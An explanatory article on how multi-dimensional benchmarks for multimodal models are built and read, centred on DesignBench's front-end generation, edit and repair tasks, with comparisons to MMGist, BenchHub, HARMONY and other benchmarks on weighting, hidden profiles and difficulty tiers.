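# How multi-dimensional benchmarks for multimodal models are designed

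## What is a multi-dimensional benchmark for multimodal models?

A multimodal language model is a language model that takes images as well as text, and in some cases audio or video. A user can give it a photograph and a question, or a picture of a web page and a request for the code that would produce the page. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are examples. Researchers also call these models MLLMs, LMMs, VLMs or LVLMs.

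A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring a model's output. Most benchmarks give each task a reference answer, which the builders prepare in advance and treat as correct. For a multiple-choice question about a chart, the reference answer is a letter, so scoring is trivial. If the task is to recreate a web page, the reference answer is the original page, and scoring is harder because two very different programs can produce the same page. The builders usually average the results over all the tasks into a single overall score, which leaderboards use to rank models.

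A multi-dimensional benchmark breaks that number down along several axes. An axis is a property used to group the results, such as the difficulty of the task, the inputs given to the model or the required programming framework. Tasks that share a value on one or more axes form a slice, such as hard repair tasks in the Angular framework. A model's profile is the set of its separate scores. A company that wants a model to repair old Angular pages learns little from an average based mostly on other kinds of tasks.

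Code that draws something suits this kind of analysis well because a tester can measure a single answer in several ways, by reading the program, running it and looking at the picture it produces.

### The tasks in DesignBench

*DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well multimodal models write front-end code, the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser and determines what the visitor sees. It criticizes earlier benchmarks on three grounds. The five it compares all set the same task, turning a picture of a page into code. They also all use plain HTML and CSS, the basic languages of web pages, although professional developers now mostly use frameworks. Finally, most studies judged only the overall quality of the finished page, without examining the code or how results changed with the difficulty of the task or with the inputs.

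The last complaint is slightly unfair to Design2Code, one of the five. *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later page-building benchmark, cites it for scoring layout blocks, colours and positions. But several measures of one finished picture don't show whether the model could have built a simpler page, or the same page with more information.

DesignBench tests models on three stages of building a page, which Xiao and colleagues call generation, edit and repair. In generation, a developer gives the model a picture of a design and gets back code. In edit, the developer asks for changes, such as a different background colour and extra buttons. In repair, somebody asks the model to fix a display fault, such as a portrait that overlaps the name beside it. Xiao and colleagues collected 900 samples for the three stages.

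| Task | The model receives | The model returns | React | Vue | Angular | Plain HTML/CSS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | a picture of the design | code for the page | 109 | 118 | 83 | 120 | 430 |
| Edit | a picture of the current page, its code and a written instruction | changed code | 108 | 105 | 66 | 80 | 359 |
| Repair | a picture of the faulty page and its code | mended code | 28 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 111 |

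React, Vue and Angular are frameworks, collections of ready-made code that developers use to build pages from reusable parts called components. Each has its own syntax, and the code has to compile before any page appears. A model can therefore get the layout right and still produce no page because it left out a closing tag in Vue or misdeclared a component in Angular. Combining three tasks with four ways of writing pages gives twelve slices, each with 27 to 120 samples.

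In an edit task, the user states what to change. A repair prompt instead lists six kinds of fault that a page can have, and the model has to work out which is present and where.

### Where the samples came from

For generation, Xiao and colleagues took 152 pages from popular open-source projects on GitHub, 158 from the 500 most visited websites, and 120 plain HTML/CSS pages from WebCode2M, an earlier collection of real pages. They saved each page as a single file, replaced its images with placeholders, and took a screenshot to use as the model's input.

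Because the pages are public, a model may have seen their code in training. To check, Xiao and colleagues compared the generated code with the original using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score was 0.15, so word-for-word copying is unlikely, though a model could still have learned what a famous page looks like.

The edit tasks come from V0 and Vue0, two services where users build interfaces by instructing an AI. Xiao and colleagues collected 541 React projects from V0 and 1,349 Vue projects from Vue0, with their histories, and kept those that compiled and had gone through at least two rounds. Every pair of consecutive versions is a potential task. The model receives the earlier version, a picture of it and the user's instruction, and the later version serves as the reference answer.

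Many of these pairs were poor because the instruction was vague or the new version did not carry it out. Five PhD students, each with three years of front-end experience, rated every instruction as clear, moderate or ambiguous and every result as terrible, good or excellent, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Only clear instructions with excellent results went into the benchmark. This makes the reference answers trustworthy, but it also removes the vague requests that real users often type, so edit scores only measure how well a model handles clear instructions.

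Neither service supplied Angular or plain HTML/CSS, so GPT-4o, one of the models under test, translated 146 of the selected samples, and the same five students checked and corrected the translations. This matches the table, which lists 66 Angular and 80 plain samples, leaving 213 originals in React and Vue. An Angular edit task in DesignBench is therefore a translated React or Vue task. This helps when comparing frameworks, because the requests are of the same kind, but the tasks are less representative of the Angular code that companies maintain.

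For the repair task, the students searched the pages of the other two tasks for display faults and found 111 faulty pages. They divided these equally and fixed them by hand, which took about five hours each, and the fixed code became the reference answers. To classify the faults, they first examined a quarter of the samples and discussed them until they agreed on a list of fault types, which they extended when they found a new one. The six types are occlusion (one element covers another), crowding, overlapping text, misalignment, poor colour or contrast, and overflow (content that runs out of its box). Misalignment accounts for 42.2% of the faults.

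The students also labelled the edits by operation (add, change or delete) and by what the operation affects (text, colour, position, size, shape or a whole component). Changes make up 55.8% of the operations and deletions only 6.1%. A benchmark collected from real use has this same imbalance, so its score for deletions is based on very few examples.

### From single screenshots to ten-turn conversations

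In *pix2code*, Beltramelli (2017) trained a neural network to produce code from a single screenshot of a user interface. For data, Beltramelli generated synthetic pairs of screenshots and source code for three platforms. Platform was thus already a dimension of sorts, although Xiao and colleagues list *pix2code* only under plain HTML/CSS.

The next benchmarks kept the same task but used different pages. WebSight and Web2Code used very large numbers of pages written by language models. Design2Code, by Chenglei Si and colleagues, instead used 484 real pages hand-picked from a public crawl of the web, and WebCode2M raised the number of real pages to 20,000. Design2Code was still in use in 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.AI presented its model GLM-5V-Turbo and included a Design2Code result in its comparison with Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as The Decoder reported.

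Several groups began adding axes in 2025. DesignBench added the type of work, the framework, difficulty, input and properties of the code. *FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered earlier stages of the working process. It has 200 tasks in which an image-generating model draws a page from a description, 1,800 multiple-choice questions that test perception of the position, size and alignment of things on a page, and 700 tasks that ask for code. The coding tasks start from a screenshot, a description in words, existing code that needs improving, or pictures of a page before and after a user's action. GPT-5 answered only 55% to 58% of the perception questions correctly, depending on the type, while human experts reached 94% to 97% on a smaller version of the test.

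*WebUIBench* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added an axis for the abilities that building a web page is supposed to require. Its 21,793 questions, from 719 websites, test whether a model can perceive a page, correct and edit HTML, match a picture to the code behind it, and generate the page. Scoring these abilities separately can reveal differences between models that generation scores alone would miss. Of the 29 models tested, Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (78 billion) scored similarly on generating pages, at 77.3 and 75.7. But InternVL2.5 scored much higher on work with HTML alone, at 90.7 against 62.1, while Qwen2-VL scored higher on perception, at 51.6 against 44.2.

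Those benchmarks mostly stop after one answer. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) adds conversation. In each of its 100 dialogues, a simulated user asks for features and design changes over ten turns, and 3,676 test cases check the results. Every request exists in two versions, one in words and one as a sketch or an annotated screenshot. Using several turns makes it possible to measure a forgetting rate, which compares the number of checks a model passes at the turn when the user requests a feature with the number of checks for those same turns that it passes at the end of the dialogue. The forgetting rate is the proportional drop between the two. For example, it rises if a model builds a working search box in turn three and overwrites it in turn eight.

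Two other benchmarks from 2026 require pages to do more. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated pages react like the originals to 871 user actions of five types, such as clicking and typing. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) divides 193 tasks into three levels of increasing size. The lowest asks for a single static page that works on desktop, tablet and phone, the middle for a site of several linked pages, and the top for a complete website with a server and a database.

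### Axes that vary the task, the input or the measurement

With so many axes about, it helps to ask of each one what the testers actually changed.

Type of work, framework, difficulty and page topic are all task axes, which divide a benchmark's samples into groups. Each group contains different tasks, so the groups may differ in more than their label. In DesignBench, for example, the plain HTML/CSS pages for generation all come from WebCode2M, while the React, Vue and Angular pages come from GitHub projects and heavily visited sites. If models do better on the plain pages, the reason may be the pages rather than the framework.

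Xiao and colleagues avoided this by having the models build pages in different frameworks from the original. They used CLIP to compare the resulting pictures. CLIP is an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content, so similar pictures get similar numbers. Averaged over all the models, plain HTML/CSS output scored above 0.72 for similarity, while Angular output scored between 0.45 and 0.55, partly because about a third of the Angular code did not compile. So the framework itself makes the task harder, whichever framework the page originally used.

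An input axis keeps the tasks the same and changes what the model receives. Removing or replacing one input to see what it contributes is called a context ablation. Xiao and colleagues ran the edit and repair tasks with the picture alone, the code alone and both, and found the code alone more useful than the picture alone. FronTalk similarly pairs requests in words with requests in drawings. Because the tasks are identical, task difficulty cannot explain a difference in results. Each condition requires another complete run.

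Some splits by input lack this property. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a ranking for web pages built from images, separate from the site's general web development ranking. Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who submit their own requests and compare two outputs. A model may place higher in the image ranking because it handles images better, or because the requests were different.

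Measurement axes are different ways of scoring the same output, with the tasks and inputs unchanged. For a repaired page in DesignBench, one score records whether the code compiles, others record whether the changes are in the right places and have the right content, and an AI judge gives a grade from 0 to 10. Adding scores takes the least extra computation of any way to get a more detailed result, because the tested model doesn't have to run again. But a compilation rate and a judge's grade are different kinds of quantity, so anyone who wants to average them must first decide how many percentage points of compilation rate equal one point of the judge's grade.

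Benchmark builders often change several things at once and give the combination one name. Between the lowest and highest levels of Vision2Web, the average number of pictures rises from 3 to 8.5, and a requirements document of about 4,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) is added to a task that had no text. The measurement changes too, since He and colleagues check static pages only for appearance but check larger sites for function as well. A lower score at the highest level shows that a model does worse on big jobs, but not whether the cause is the length of the document, the number of pages or the server code.

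Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, raise a more basic objection to task axes. They argue that generation, modification and repair all act on the same code in a real project, so a change to the layout can break a working shopping cart. A benchmark that tests each kind of work on separate samples cannot detect this. In their own benchmark, Webdev-Bench, requirements for 40 projects arrive in rounds, and an AI agent operates the finished applications and grades 1,125 checks hidden from the model under test. The objection seems right, but this design makes some failures harder to diagnose. When a check fails after several rounds, it can be unclear whether the cause was a poor first version or a careless later change.

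### Results of current models

Xiao and colleagues tested nine models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a small and a large version each of Llama 3.2 Vision, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. All are long out of date, so DesignBench's figures don't show what a model can do at the end of 2026, but they are still useful for seeing how the benchmark's axes behave.

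Each of RefCraft's 300 tasks combines screenshots of one to five existing pages with a written request, for instance to take the colours from one page and the layout from another. The model can render the page it builds, look at it and revise it. GPT-6 Astra came first of nine models with 52.12 points out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 came fifth with 44.61.

Those numbers look low partly because of how Wang and colleagues compute them. They score each task on the individual requirements (B), the page's essential functions (C) and whether the page uses the reference pages as the user asked (R). The task's score is the lowest of the three, min(B, C, R), and the overall score is the average over tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 75.68 on B, 94.89 on C and 57.93 on R, so it met far more than half of what users asked for. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the reference pages better, averaging 65.00 on R, but finished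 last with an overall score of 19.01 because its pages so often failed at something essential, averaging 33.44 on C.

Dou and colleagues tested models on the middle level of Vision2Web and averaged their scores for appearance and function. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.5, GPT-5.4 scored 57.9, and WebCoder, a much smaller model that they trained for this kind of work, scored 62.4. WebCoder was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on function (67.1 against 65.9) and slightly behind on appearance (57.7 against 59.1). With 66 tasks, differences of about a point are too small to draw conclusions from.

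Vals AI's Vibe Code Bench includes results for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.52%, and Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are among the next five. Models build whole web applications from written specifications, without a picture to follow, and are scored on how many tests the application passes. RefCraft instead scores each task by its weakest component. Because the scoring differs, the gap between 83.52 on Vibe Code Bench and 52.12 on RefCraft doesn't measure how much harder pictures make the work.

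## What does a single overall score hide?

An overall score can mislead even within one benchmark that scores every model by the same rule. Critics argue that strengths can cancel weaknesses in an average, so two very different models look alike. They also argue that the mix of tasks acts as hidden weights, because a benchmark with many tasks of one kind favours models that are good at that kind. A third criticism is that some tasks inflate the total if models can solve them without the ability they were meant to test.

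The claims call for different remedies. Reporting separate scores reveals a weakness that an average hides, and stating the weights lets readers dispute them, but neither helps if the tasks are poor.

### How strengths cancel weaknesses

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy couldn't have known that one group's error rate was about forty times another's. The paper also cites an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital might replace its radiologists with the system because of its overall result, but the cancers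 it missed are a reason to use both.

Language models show the same pattern. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 text benchmarks whose 839,000 questions are labeled by subject, skill and cultural setting. In its English experiments, 15 text models with freely downloadable weights answered 32,954 of the questions. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by five percentage points or less, the median difference was 1.24 points. The same pairs differed more within individual subjects. Their average gap per subject, regardless of which model was ahead, had a median of 4.70 points. Random error explains part of the increase, because chance differences between two models add to the subject gaps but tend to cancel out in overall accuracy.

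Newer models have uneven profiles too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten current models treat people in simulated text conversations. Positive criteria check for helpful behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, and negative criteria check that the model avoids harmful behaviour, such as doing the student's thinking. GLM-5.2 came ninth on the positive criteria overall but first on those for supporting creative work, where it passed 90.6%. Across the ten models, pass rates ranged from 59.2% to 75.1% on the positive criteria and from 29.8% to 68.4% on the negative ones. Merging the two into one score would hide that the models differ most in avoiding harm, although it would change their order little, because the two rankings nearly agree.

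### How the mix of tasks sets the weights

An ordinary average over all the tasks is a weighted average of the slices:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here sᵢ is the model's score on slice i, and wᵢ is that slice's share of the tasks. Suppose a front-end test has generation and repair tasks, and model A is better at generation while model B is better at repair.

| | Generation | Repair | Overall with 80 generation and 20 repair tasks | Overall with 50 of each |
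|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 72% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 68% | 65% |

Model A wins the first test by four points and loses the second by five, though neither model has changed. The two totals are equal when generation makes up two thirds of the tasks, and A leads when its share is higher. The ranking can change only because each model is better at one kind of task. If A led on both generation and repair, it would lead with any mix of the two. Readers can therefore also use separate scores to tell whether the choice of weights affects which model ranks first.

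Repair accounts for 111 of DesignBench's 900 samples. It would have a weight of 12% in an average over samples and 33% in an average over the three tasks. The 12% depends on how many faulty pages the students happened to find, and neither weight is based on how much repair matters to developers. Burnell and colleagues make the same complaint about BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, where understanding sports counts as much towards the overall score as causal reasoning.

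General-purpose tests also weight subjects differently, which an overall score hides. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* estimates that questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena's requests but more than half of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are on science and technology, so a model's scores on the English and Korean exams may differ because of the subjects rather than the language.

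BenchHub compared how 15 models ranked in science with how they ranked in art and sports. In 31 of the 105 possible pairs (29.5%), the model that led in one area trailed in the other. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because the two models perform about equally well. A model assigned the subject labels and was right about 87% of the time in a check. Random labelling errors are unlikely to have produced the reversals, though, because they would mostly make the two areas look more alike.

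A second experiment in the same study changed only the mix of questions. It drew 100 test sets of 1,000 questions each under four recipes, two of which copied the subject mixes of existing benchmarks. Between recipes, a model's average English score moved by 3.39 points on average and 4.95 at most. A shift of that size matters little when one model leads by 20 points, but models next to each other on a leaderboard are often separated by less than the shift.

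ImpactBench's 809 criteria come from 26 benchmarks of very different sizes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues first counted every conversation equally, which gives large benchmarks more influence, and then counted every benchmark equally. This change moved GPT-5.6 Luna from second place to fourth on avoiding harm. On the positive criteria, GPT-5.6 Terra led Luna by 0.2 points, but leaving out either of two large benchmarks put Luna ahead.

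### HARMONY, a test of whether an average is representative

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a single number, HARMONY, that should show when an average represents its parts badly. The first step in calculating it is to divide a benchmark into k subdomains, which are groups of related questions. In the main study, a clustering program groups questions that lead a model to predict similar words.

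For each subdomain i, let wᵢ be its share of the questions, sᵢ the model's accuracy on it, and μ the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark. The next step measures how close each subdomain lies to the overall result:

Kᵢ = exp(−((sᵢ − μ)/b)²)

Kᵢ is 1 when the subdomain's accuracy equals the average and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The constant b controls how fast it falls. Multiplying by the subdomain's size and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives

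pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

and HARMONY is the normalized entropy of these shares:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread. H is 1 when all subdomains have equal shares and close to 0 when one subdomain has nearly everything.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 36 text models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then made the benchmarks more balanced by removing questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, but it often changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. They had cut more questions from the low-HARMONY benchmarks, which could have explained the larger changes, but the pattern held when they cut the same share from every benchmark.

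HARMONY can also fall while the average rises. On an instruction-following test, Qwen3-8B scored higher than the smaller Qwen3-4B (80.1 against 76.3) but had a lower HARMONY (0.799 against 0.818), so its performance was less even.

The measure has two weaknesses that follow from the formula. First, if a model is equally accurate on every subdomain, every Kᵢ is 1 and the shares pᵢ are just the sizes of the subdomains. With two subdomains holding 90% and 10% of the questions, H is then 0.47, although the average score is exactly right for both. Second, b grows with the typical spread of the model's own scores, so a model that scores 50%, 60% and 70% on three subdomains of equal size gets the same HARMONY, about 0.98, as one that scores 58%, 60% and 62%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended HARMONY to describe the pattern of the scores and not the size of the gaps, but a user choosing a model will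 usually care about the size. They recommend it as a supplement to subdomain scores, and it seems to have little use without them.

Subdomain scores can also mislead, because some subdomains have very few questions. On MMLU's 102 college physics questions, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-4B overall, 69.6% to 58.8%. The smaller model did better on special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%), but it led by only two questions out of 14 in relativity and one out of six in electromagnetism, far too few to conclude that it knows more about either.

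### What MMGist removed

BenchHub and HARMONY both concern text models. The most complete audit for models that take images is *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which also tests the claim that unsuitable tasks inflate the overall score. Yuan and colleagues pooled 23,250 items from 18 widely used benchmarks of questions about images and applied three filters.

| Filter | An item goes if | Removed | Left |
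|---|---|---|---|
| Image not needed | models often answer it correctly from the text alone | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation | models nearly always answer it correctly | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defects | reviewers confirm a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the first filter, Yuan and colleagues had five models each answer every question eight times without the picture. They discarded questions with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions, since guessing already gets half of those right. To remove saturated questions, they had twelve models from five companies each answer the remaining ones eight times with the picture, and discarded those with an average accuracy above 90%.

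The search for defects began with five rules, which flagged 5,477 suspicious items, such as those that no model ever answered correctly or those where most of the models' answers agreed with each other but not with the reference answer. Five models then judged every flagged item, and judged it again after receiving one another's verdicts. If at least three judged it defective, human experts made the final decision. They confirmed defects in almost 18% of the items that had survived the first two filters. Items that look difficult are often defective, and defective items lower scores, whereas items that don't need the picture raise them.

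The share of items kept varied widely between benchmarks. ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles built to be extremely hard, kept 96.0% of its items. MMMU, which contains university-level questions in many disciplines and has been a standard test for multimodal models, kept 15.7%.

Yuan and colleagues scored 27 models on both the full pool and the remaining 7,262 items. The average fell by 20.3 points, from about 62% to about 42%. Scores for expert knowledge fell most, from 72.9% to 40.3%, and scores for visual logic (puzzles about patterns and rules) fell least, from 31.1% to 22.5%.

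They take the drop as a sign that the discarded items had inflated the scores. That seems right for questions that models can answer without looking at the picture. It is less convincing for the saturated items, because any filter that discards questions models get right will lower the average. A model that reads an easy chart correctly has really read the chart, and removing the question makes the test harder without correcting any mistake in it.

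The claim that MMGist separates models 78% better also calls for caution, because that figure is the rise in the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The mean fell by a third, which raises the ratio even if the models are no further apart. The standard deviation rose by about a fifth, as did the gap between the five best and five worst models. This is still an improvement, and MMGist has fewer than a third as many items.

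### Profiles behind similar averages

MMGist reports seven abilities separately. Yuan and colleagues give Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as an example of a jagged profile, since it scored 77.2% on spatial understanding and 31.5% on visual logic. However, most of that 45.7-point gap arises because the visual logic tasks are harder. The average model scored 60.4% on spatial understanding and 22.5% on visual logic, a gap of 37.9 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is above average on both. To find a model's particular strengths, a reader has to compare it with other models on the same ability, as in this selection from the results.

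| Score (%) | GPT-5 | Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | Mean of all 27 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 46.1 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 46.6 | 36.8 |
| Expert knowledge | 60.9 | 54.5 | 54.9 | 41.7 | 40.3 |
| Visual logic | 25.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 | 28.1 | 22.5 |
| Visual perception | 58.5 | 63.2 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 52.4 |
| Diagrams and text in images | 58.6 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 55.4 | 56.4 |
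| Spatial understanding | 63.6 | 72.0 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 60.4 |
| Medicine | 46.6 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| **Average, abilities weighted equally** | 51.4 | 52.4 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 43.0 |
| **Average, items weighted equally** | 52.9 | 50.8 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 41.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B are level on both averages, but Sonnet is 13.2 points ahead on expert knowledge and Qwen is 9.6 points ahead on spatial understanding. Someone who needs a model to interpret technical figures and someone who needs one to locate objects in a room should probably choose different models.

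GPT-5 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini are a real case like the invented example of models A and B. Doubao leads by a point when the seven abilities count equally, but GPT-5 leads by 2.1 points when every question counts equally. GPT-5 is ahead only on expert knowledge and medicine, which have more than their share of the questions.

Profiles also show where groups of models differ. Closed models, which companies offer only as a service, beat the larger open ones by 8.5 points on the equally weighted average. The gap is 16.5 points on expert knowledge but only 2.9 on spatial understanding.

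### The reply: the ranking barely moved

MMGist also supplies the best argument for keeping an overall score. After Yuan and colleagues had thrown away more than two thirds of the items, the ranking of the 27 models was almost the same as before. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places a model moves. The squared moves add up to 50, which gives a correlation of 0.98 for 27 models. The top three kept their places, and 21 models moved by at most one place. The ranking that weights abilities equally and the one that weights items equally also correlate at 0.98, even though GPT-5 and Doubao swap places.

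So an average that takes little compute may be enough for someone who only wants to rank models. Running Qwen3.5-27B once on all 18 benchmarks took 775 hours of GPU time. The result also weakens the claim about unsuitable tasks, because items that don't need the picture raised nearly every model's score. That makes the scores themselves misleading but leaves the ranking mostly intact.

The correlation is reassuringly high partly because the models differ so much in ability. They range from small ones with about two billion parameters to the flagships of large companies, and almost any reasonable test would put most of them in the same order. But buyers usually choose between models with similar scores. In the full pool, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B all scored between 69.6% and 70.0%. On the filtered items, their scores spread over 4.3 points, and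 GPT-5 went from first of the four to last. A change like that barely affects a correlation over all 27 models. The correlation also compares one average with another, so it can't show whether either average represents a model's separate abilities.

### Choosing a model, tracking progress and diagnosing faults

How much detail a report needs depends on how the reader will use it. Someone choosing a model needs a score weighted to match the intended work. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tries this for a legal chatbot, selecting questions that involve law, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, second on a general mix of questions, swapped places with Qwen3-Next-80B to come first, and Qwen3-32B fell from third to outside the top five. The top two were still the same models, though, and in a second case, a guide to traditional Korean art, the general mix and the tailored one produced the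 same winner. A general ranking is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, and the tailored test is most useful for the final choice.

An overall score is useful for tracking progress from year to year. It is less noisy than a score on any subset because it uses all the tasks, and its hidden weights do less harm if they stay fixed. The BenchHub study acknowledges that overall scores are vital for this purpose. But they work only while the tasks still have room for improvement. In MMGist's original pool, 49.7% of the items already had an average accuracy above 90%, so half the test could record almost no further progress. An average can also stay nearly flat while a model changes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues followed two OLMo 2 models through training and found that, after an early dip, performance became steadily more even across subdomains while overall accuracy rose only slightly.

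Developers looking for a model's faults need the most detail. Yuan and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, settings that control how long a model works on a problem before answering. Between low and high, the overall average rose by 3.8 points, but scores improved by 10.2 points in science and mathematics and by only 1.5 in visual perception. Extra reasoning evidently does little for a model that has misread the picture, which a developer could not have learned from the overall average. Yuan and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study, and found that 41.5% were errors of reasoning about a picture it had perceived correctly, while 22.8% were errors of perception.

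Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break results down by any feature likely to affect performance, and that benchmark builders vary those features systematically and label every task with them. They acknowledge that labelling is laborious, detailed results take up space, and small subsets can show differences by chance, so they advise choosing the important features in advance where possible. *Rigor in AI* (2025) suggests a related precaution against selective reporting, which is that researchers register, before a study begins, which results they will report. This matters more with a profile, because a company with seven scores can advertise whichever one its model leads on.

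Burnell and colleagues also want researchers to publish the result for every task. They cite an analysis of papers at leading AI conferences in which only 4% reported their results in full. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies of evaluation practice, still lists reporting as a weak area. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* goes further than Burnell and colleagues and attributes inflated claims about what models can do to the focus on overall scores. It proposes a shared archive, OpenEval, which already holds 10 million responses to 155,000 benchmark items. With data like this, a reader who disagrees with a benchmark's weights can recalculate the ranking without rerunning any models.

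## How are tasks sorted by difficulty, and do the tiers hold?

Benchmark builders have to judge how hard a task is, whereas they can see directly whether it uses a framework such as Angular. They judge difficulty in five main ways: computing a score from features of the task, asking annotators, measuring the length of the reference answer, treating one kind of task as harder than another, and looking at which tasks models fail. The first four are predictions. The tiers hold if models do worse on tasks with harder labels.

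### Page features, annotators' labels and the length of the fix

DesignBench uses a different method for each of its three kinds of work. For generation, Xiao and colleagues compute difficulty from the page. Their original rule used the size of the screenshot. Pages smaller than 1000 × 1000 pixels were easy, pages larger than 2000 × 2000 were hard, and the rest were medium. The current version of DesignBench uses a score instead:

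S = 0.25(I + U + C + L)

Each letter stands for one feature of the page. The cut-offs between the tiers are 30 and 80, so a page with a score of 50 is medium.

A rule like this takes little effort to apply, and two people who apply it to the same page get the same tier. But somebody has to guess which features matter and how much. Even with equal coefficients, a feature that varies much more than the others will decide most of the tiers by itself. S is also an average, so pages with very different feature values can get the same score. Values of 100, 40, 30 and 30 give 50, as do four values of 50. Screenshot size had a plainer fault, because a very long page may just repeat the same news item forty times.

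Researchers can test whether a feature makes tasks harder. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) looked at how models fail on tasks that require close inspection of a picture. When models counted objects, they usually counted too few, and the share they missed grew with the number of objects, so that number is a sensible basis for tiers. When models had to trace a route through a picture, most attempts went wrong within the first one or two moves and no model traced a single route correctly to the end, so tiers based on route length would have shown almost no difference in difficulty.

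DesignBench's annotators labelled each edit instruction as easy, medium or hard. Xiao and colleagues say the labels mainly depend on how many operations an instruction requires. Annotators can notice things that a formula leaves out, such as a short request that disturbs the whole layout. But other annotators might choose different labels, and the labels record what an experienced front-end developer expects to be hard.

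DesignBench rates a repair task as easy if the reference fix changes fewer than 10 lines and hard if it changes more than 30. The count is objective once a fix exists, but it is a poor measure of how hard the fault is to find. Fixing a portrait that covers a name may take only one changed line, and the hard part is finding that line. The benchmark's results suggest that finding faults is a large part of the problem, since the models identified the type of fault correctly only 27% of the time on average. The count also depends on who wrote the fix, because one developer might change a shared style rule while another changes the same value in twelve places.

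### DesignBench's results by tier

These results come from the first version of DesignBench, which still sorted generation tasks into difficulty tiers by screenshot size. Generation scores are CLIP similarities with a maximum of 1. Edit and repair scores are an AI judge's grades out of 10.

| Model | Repair: easy | medium | hard | Edit: easy | medium | hard | Generation: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
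| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.21 | 6.81 | 6.93 | 8.64 | 8.32 | 7.61 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 6.93 | 6.46 | 5.53 | 8.73 | 7.95 | 8.19 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.07 | 6.21 | 4.19 | 9.05 | 7.84 | 7.51 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 5.35 | 4.90 | 4.39 | 6.54 | 6.83 | 5.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 3.91 | 4.07 | 2.41 | 5.88 | 5.05 | 5.24 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
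| Pixtral 124B | 7.30 | 6.56 | 5.66 | 8.69 | 7.91 | 6.98 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Pixtral 12B | 6.76 | 5.84 | 5.30 | 8.26 | 7.63 | 6.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 7.12 | 6.06 | 5.57 | 7.78 | 6.81 | 6.72 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.05 | 3.46 | 2.83 | 2.71 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| **Mean** | 5.86 | 5.39 | 4.56 | 7.45 | 6.80 | 6.37 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

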